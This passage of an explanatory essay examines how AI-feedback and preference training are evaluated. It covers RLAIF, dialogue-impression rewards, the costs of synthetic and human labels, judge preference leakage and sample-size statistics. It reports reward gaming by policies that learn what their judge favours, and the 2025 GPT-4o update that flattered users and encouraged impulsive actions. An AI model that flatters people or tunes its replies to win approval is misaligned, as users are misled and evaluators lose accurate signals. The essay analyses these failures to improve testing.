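| Harmless replies: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The policies trained for helpfulness tied in human evaluations, even though the reward model trained on machine labels matched 67.8% of human preferences on new pairs, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. Direct-RLAIF, which used no reward model, beat the starting model in 66% of comparisons.

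RLAIF's lead on harmlessness was statistically significant, but that test didn't measure whether the replies were useful, so a policy that refused every request would score close to 100%. The helpfulness result is more informative, although a tie in a test of this size doesn't rule out a small difference.

How the team chose which version of each policy to test may also have helped. They took four high-reward versions from each training run, had a language model compare them with the starting model, and read a dozen examples themselves. These checks would probably have caught the kind of collapse in which Gandhi and colleagues' judge-trained models never won against human lines. The result therefore supports RLAIF with some human checking, rather than training until the reward stops rising.

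Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, tested rewards for a user's impression of a whole conversation. People rated 1,600 Japanese conversations from 0 to 10 on 12 impressions, such as empathy, trust and how easy it was to keep talking. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained to predict these ratings. On held-out conversations, its predictions had correlations of 0.76 to 0.89 with the ratings, compared with 0.18 to 0.41 for prompted GPT-3.5.

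The researchers used each impression as a reward to train two dialogue models, CALM2 and Youri, with both PPO and DPO. One person then compared 100 sets of replies for each impression, ranking the original model and the two trained versions from 1 (best) to 3. DPO improved the average rank in 20 of 24 cases. "Ease", the impression that continuing the dialogue was easy, was among the exceptions for both models:

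| Reward and model | AI score, before and after DPO | Average human rank, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, CALM2 | 4.77 → 5.17 | 2.19 → 1.44 |
| Ease, CALM2 | 6.71 → 7.24 | 1.74 → 2.01 |
| Ease, Youri | 6.60 → 6.96 | 1.73 → 1.90 |

The AI score for ease rose in both models while the human ranking got worse. Yoshida's team also found that the reward model gave high scores to dull replies such as "Yes", as long as they sounded natural.

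The published win rates count ties as wins, so they can overstate how often the rater preferred the trained models. CALM2 trained with DPO had a win rate of 57% but a worse average rank than the original when the reward was agency, the impression that the system spoke from its own perspective. DPO improved naturalness for 11 of 12 rewards in CALM2, but for only 6 of 12 in Youri. The study had only one rater, so it can't show how far other people would agree. The results do suggest that rewards for empathy or trust can change replies in a way that a person notices.

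### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and machine labels, but a developer with a fixed budget can buy far more machine labels. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) therefore compared datasets of equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?*. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic pair about helpfulness costs $0.0102. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

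A small Tülu model made the synthetic pairs by writing both sides of a conversation and then two versions of the final reply. Qwen3-32B judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority decided the label. Judging accounted for nearly 99% of the cost. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred replies and then trained them with DPO. They measured how often each model's reply beat the preferred reply on 2,048 prompts from Anthropic's test data.

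Most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 then levelled off, while Olmo 3's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when spending reached $1,000. At the same point, the share of Olmo's replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues think data quality limited the gains, since one small model wrote every conversation and one judge labelled every pair.

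Spending $1,000 or less on HelpSteer3, the best human data, hardly helped. Spending $13,000, which paid for 10,000 pairs, gave better results than the best synthetic data for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. The first few hundred human pairs cut Qwen's win rate from 41% to about 20%, and it recovered only after about 6,000 pairs.

Human labels also varied greatly in quality. In one collection, the preferences come from the scores of Reddit comments, and all three models performed worse after training on it than before. Lee's team had found no meaningful gain from the same collection after correcting for length. A Reddit comment can score highly because it is funny or was posted early, as well as because it is helpful.

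The average result of mixing human and synthetic data almost never beat the better source alone. The researchers split $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% on human data. At the 99% split, they got 9,900 human pairs and about 12,700 synthetic pairs. For Llama's summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Lee's team also saw no gain from adding machine labels to human ones for summaries. Xu and colleagues made a small number of human labels useful by sending people only the pairs that a judge was likely to get wrong, which neither of the other studies did.

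The human and synthetic pairs differed in their conversations and replies as well as their labels, so some of the synthetic advantage may come from what the Tülu model wrote. The synthetic conversations also imitated the length and format of Anthropic's data, which supplied the test prompts. That similarity can't fully explain the advantage, because Anthropic's own human-labelled pairs did worse than HelpSteer3.

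A more serious limit is that another language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the comparisons behind every win rate. Two of the researchers checked its judgements on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, it agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. With 50 comparisons, the 76% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. If the judge wrongly favoured the model trained on synthetic data in one comparison out of ten, the error could add 10 points to that model's win rate but would cause only about five disagreements in the check, which would look like ordinary differences of opinion.

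The judge's errors did not necessarily favour synthetic data. Models trained on synthetic data wrote much shorter replies, averaging 82 tokens compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3, so a bias towards longer replies would have counted against them. The study is good evidence that synthetic data is a cheap way to start, but weaker evidence about the exact budget at which people would begin to prefer a model trained on human labels.

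### Training and testing with similar judges

Banerjee's team used models from different families for labelling and testing, which reduces the risk of a circular evaluation. Suppose the judge that labels the training data scores confident predictions higher. The policy then learns to tell a tenant that she will win her case. If the same judge compares the trained policy with the original, the win rate rises because the policy has learned what that judge favours, even though the tenant may be no better off. A larger test would not fix this.

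*Preference Leakage* measured how much teacher models favour their own students when judging them. The leakage score is the amount by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate from both judges, as a percentage of that average. For two Mistral students, one taught by GPT-4o and one by Gemini, the score was 28.7% on Arena-Hard. If the students were equally good, each would have won 64% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 36% of those judged by the other teacher.

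The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the size of the effect depends on the models. It was strongest in the smallest students and grew with the share of synthetic data in their training. The main experiments used imitation instead of preference labels, but a policy trained on a judge's preferences could learn to match them in the same way.

Changing the judge helps only if the new judge has different preferences. Two recent judges can disagree even about which method is better. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), which studies when AI companions should use what they remember, had GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 compare the same 400 pairs of replies. Overall, GPT-6 Pro preferred the new method by 15.3 percentage points and Fable preferred it by 22.8. For the 80 pairs written by a GPT model, however, GPT-6 Pro preferred the old method by 6.2 points, while Fable preferred the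 new one by 17.5. Neither result for these 80 pairs was conclusive because the sample was so small.

Human ratings can also support the model judges' verdicts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting model on 150 pairs. The majority vote of four model judges gave the trained policy 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses, while the human majority gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses. People called many more ties, but with ties excluded they favoured the trained policy at least as often as the judges did. The annotators were not experts, so their ratings are better evidence that the trained policy is preferred than of how large the preference is.

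### A sound human test

In a good test, raters don't know which model wrote each reply, and the order of the replies is random. The prompts should come from the people who will use the assistant. If the developer picks prompts that resemble the training data, the test may miss failures on other kinds of prompts. Raters should be able to call a tie, and the developer should decide how to treat ties before seeing the results and report them separately.

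The Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues met most of these conditions. The site assigned the trained models to random users, hid the models' names until after the vote, and matched each pair about 190 times. The report gave a margin of error for every score. But Arena's users can't always tell whether an answer is true, and a vote on one reply doesn't show how the assistant would handle a long conversation.

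The number of comparisons determines how small a difference the test can detect. If a policy wins 55% of 400 independent comparisons, the standard error is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) ≈ 0.025

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 5 percentage points, so the true win rate probably lies between 50% and 60%. This is barely enough to conclude that people prefer the policy. With 100 comparisons, the margin would be about 10 points, and the same 55% could easily be due to chance. A developer would need about 2,400 comparisons to distinguish a 52% win rate from an even split.

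Several votes on the same conversation count for less than votes on different ones. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology each compared replies from three models in 30 conversations. The replies were anonymous and in random order, and ties were possible. This gives 450 choices, but they cover only 50 conversations, with about nine votes on each. If votes on the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is:

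450 / (1 + 8 × 0.3) ≈ 132

The margin around a 55% win rate would then be about 8.5 points instead of 4.6. A developer with money for 450 votes would usually learn more from 450 conversations with one vote each, unless the aim is to measure how much raters disagree.

### The GPT-4o update

Even a large test with real users can measure the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

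The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward.

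Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

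By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This failure did not require a language-model judge. People gave both the thumbs ratings and the reactions in the A/B tests, but these mainly recorded immediate approval. The tenant may give a thumbs-up to the sympathetic but false claim that landlords can never charge for floors. Her considered judgement is the one she would make after a housing lawyer explained the error, or after she lost the dispute. Training on her first reaction and then testing with other users' first reactions is circular in the same way as using one judge for both training and testing.

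OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems in a model, even when A/B tests look good.

A developer can get closer to people's considered judgement by asking users again after a few weeks, or by showing raters an expert's notes before they choose. Long-term satisfaction is not enough, because some users never learn that the advice was bad. If a sympathetic assistant persuades a tenant to give up a deposit she could have recovered, she may remain satisfied with the assistant for years.
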